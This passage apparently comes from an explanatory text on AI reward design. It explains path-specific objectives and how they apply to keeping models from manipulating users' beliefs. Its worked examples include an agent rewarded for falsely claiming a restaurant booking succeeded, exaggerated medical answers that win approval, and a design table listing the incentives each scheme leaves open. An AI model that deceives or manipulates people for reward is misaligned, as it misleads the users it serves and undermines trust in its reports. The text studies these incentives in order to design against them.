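Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a more general approach. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The developer draws a diagram of how the agent's actions lead to reward, then trains the agent only on the reward its actions produce through paths that avoid the delicate part.

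Let a be the action, Z the delicate part and U the reward. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is whatever the action makes of Z. A path-specific objective uses

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is what Z would have been under a default action ā. The agent gets no credit for changing Z, so it has no incentive to do so.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. Under the path-specific objective, the training process evaluates each action as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

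The method suits tasks whose success doesn't depend on what the listener believes. Suppose a user's rating gives 5 points for having a restaurant table and 3 for believing they have one. After a failed booking, an honest report earns 0, a false claim of success earns 3, and finding a table elsewhere earns 8. If the developer treats the user's belief as delicate and uses the honest report as the default, the false claim earns 0, the same as the honest report, and finding a table elsewhere earns 5.

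The diagnosis is harder because the answer is meant to change the patient's belief. Suppose the reward is approval and the default is a plain statement that leaves the patient at 0.6. Every wording then gets a reward of 0.6, so the model has no incentive to exaggerate, but also none to inform the patient.

A narrower exclusion might work better. A fixed program could reduce each answer to its claims, evidence and stated probability, in neutral language, and show only that to the simulated reader. Tone, length and pressure would then earn no reward, but selective evidence still could. If the neutral version of the one-sided answer left the reader at 0.8, an approval reward would still score it above the honest answer, which leaves the reader at 0.6. An accuracy reward would score it lower, because its expected squared error would be 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the honest answer. Excluding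 routes of influence therefore works best alongside an accuracy reward.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect doesn't remove the effect. They tested their method in a simulated recommendation system where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed preferences. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it rarely harms it. Tone probably fails this condition, because models pick up a confident style from ordinary text. The patient reads the original answer, not the neutral version, and could still end up at 0.95.

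The paper shows that a frozen model of a person's preferences is a special case of its method, since the agent can't gain by changing what the person wants. A frozen simulated reader doesn't offer the same protection, because the reward depends on its belief, which changes with every answer even though the reader's parameters stay fixed.

Developers also face practical obstacles. Someone has to draw the causal diagram and decide which parts are delicate, and that decision is partly ethical. When effects unfold over several steps, developers can't tell from experiments alone how much reward came through each route, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

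### What each design needs and leaves open

Developers can combine these designs, some of which make up for each other's weaknesses. They can also leave human readers' responses out of the reward and use them only to test the finished model. If patients who read "likely, about 60%" come away believing the probability is 80%, the developer can change the table or shorten the explanations without rewarding the model for changing what patients believe.

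| Design | What it needs | Incentive that remains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the stated probability | Questions with known answers | None to change beliefs, but any added approval reward can still shape the prose | Weaker calibration on new subjects; some readers ignore or misread numbers |
| Fixed table of phrases | A good estimate of credence and data on how people read each phrase | None to change beliefs, but the explanation stays unregulated | Slightly lower accuracy in tests; phrases mean different things to different readers |
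| Accuracy reward with varied, frozen readers | Known answers and simulated readers checked against people | To use bad evidence for true claims and to exploit quirks the readers share | More computation and repeated human tests; less tailored answers if personal details are hidden |
| Penalties on the means used | A reliable detector of invented evidence and pressure | To use tactics the detector misses, or whose gain exceeds the penalty | Checking every answer; some honest arguments penalized by mistake |
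| Feedback after the outcome | Real or simulated consequences | To exaggerate when this improves decisions, and to cause harms nobody discovers | Long delays, or errors in the simulation |
| Path-specific objective | A causal diagram, a default action and usually a simulation | To select evidence, if that route stays open | Difficult modelling; harmful side effects may continue without any incentive |
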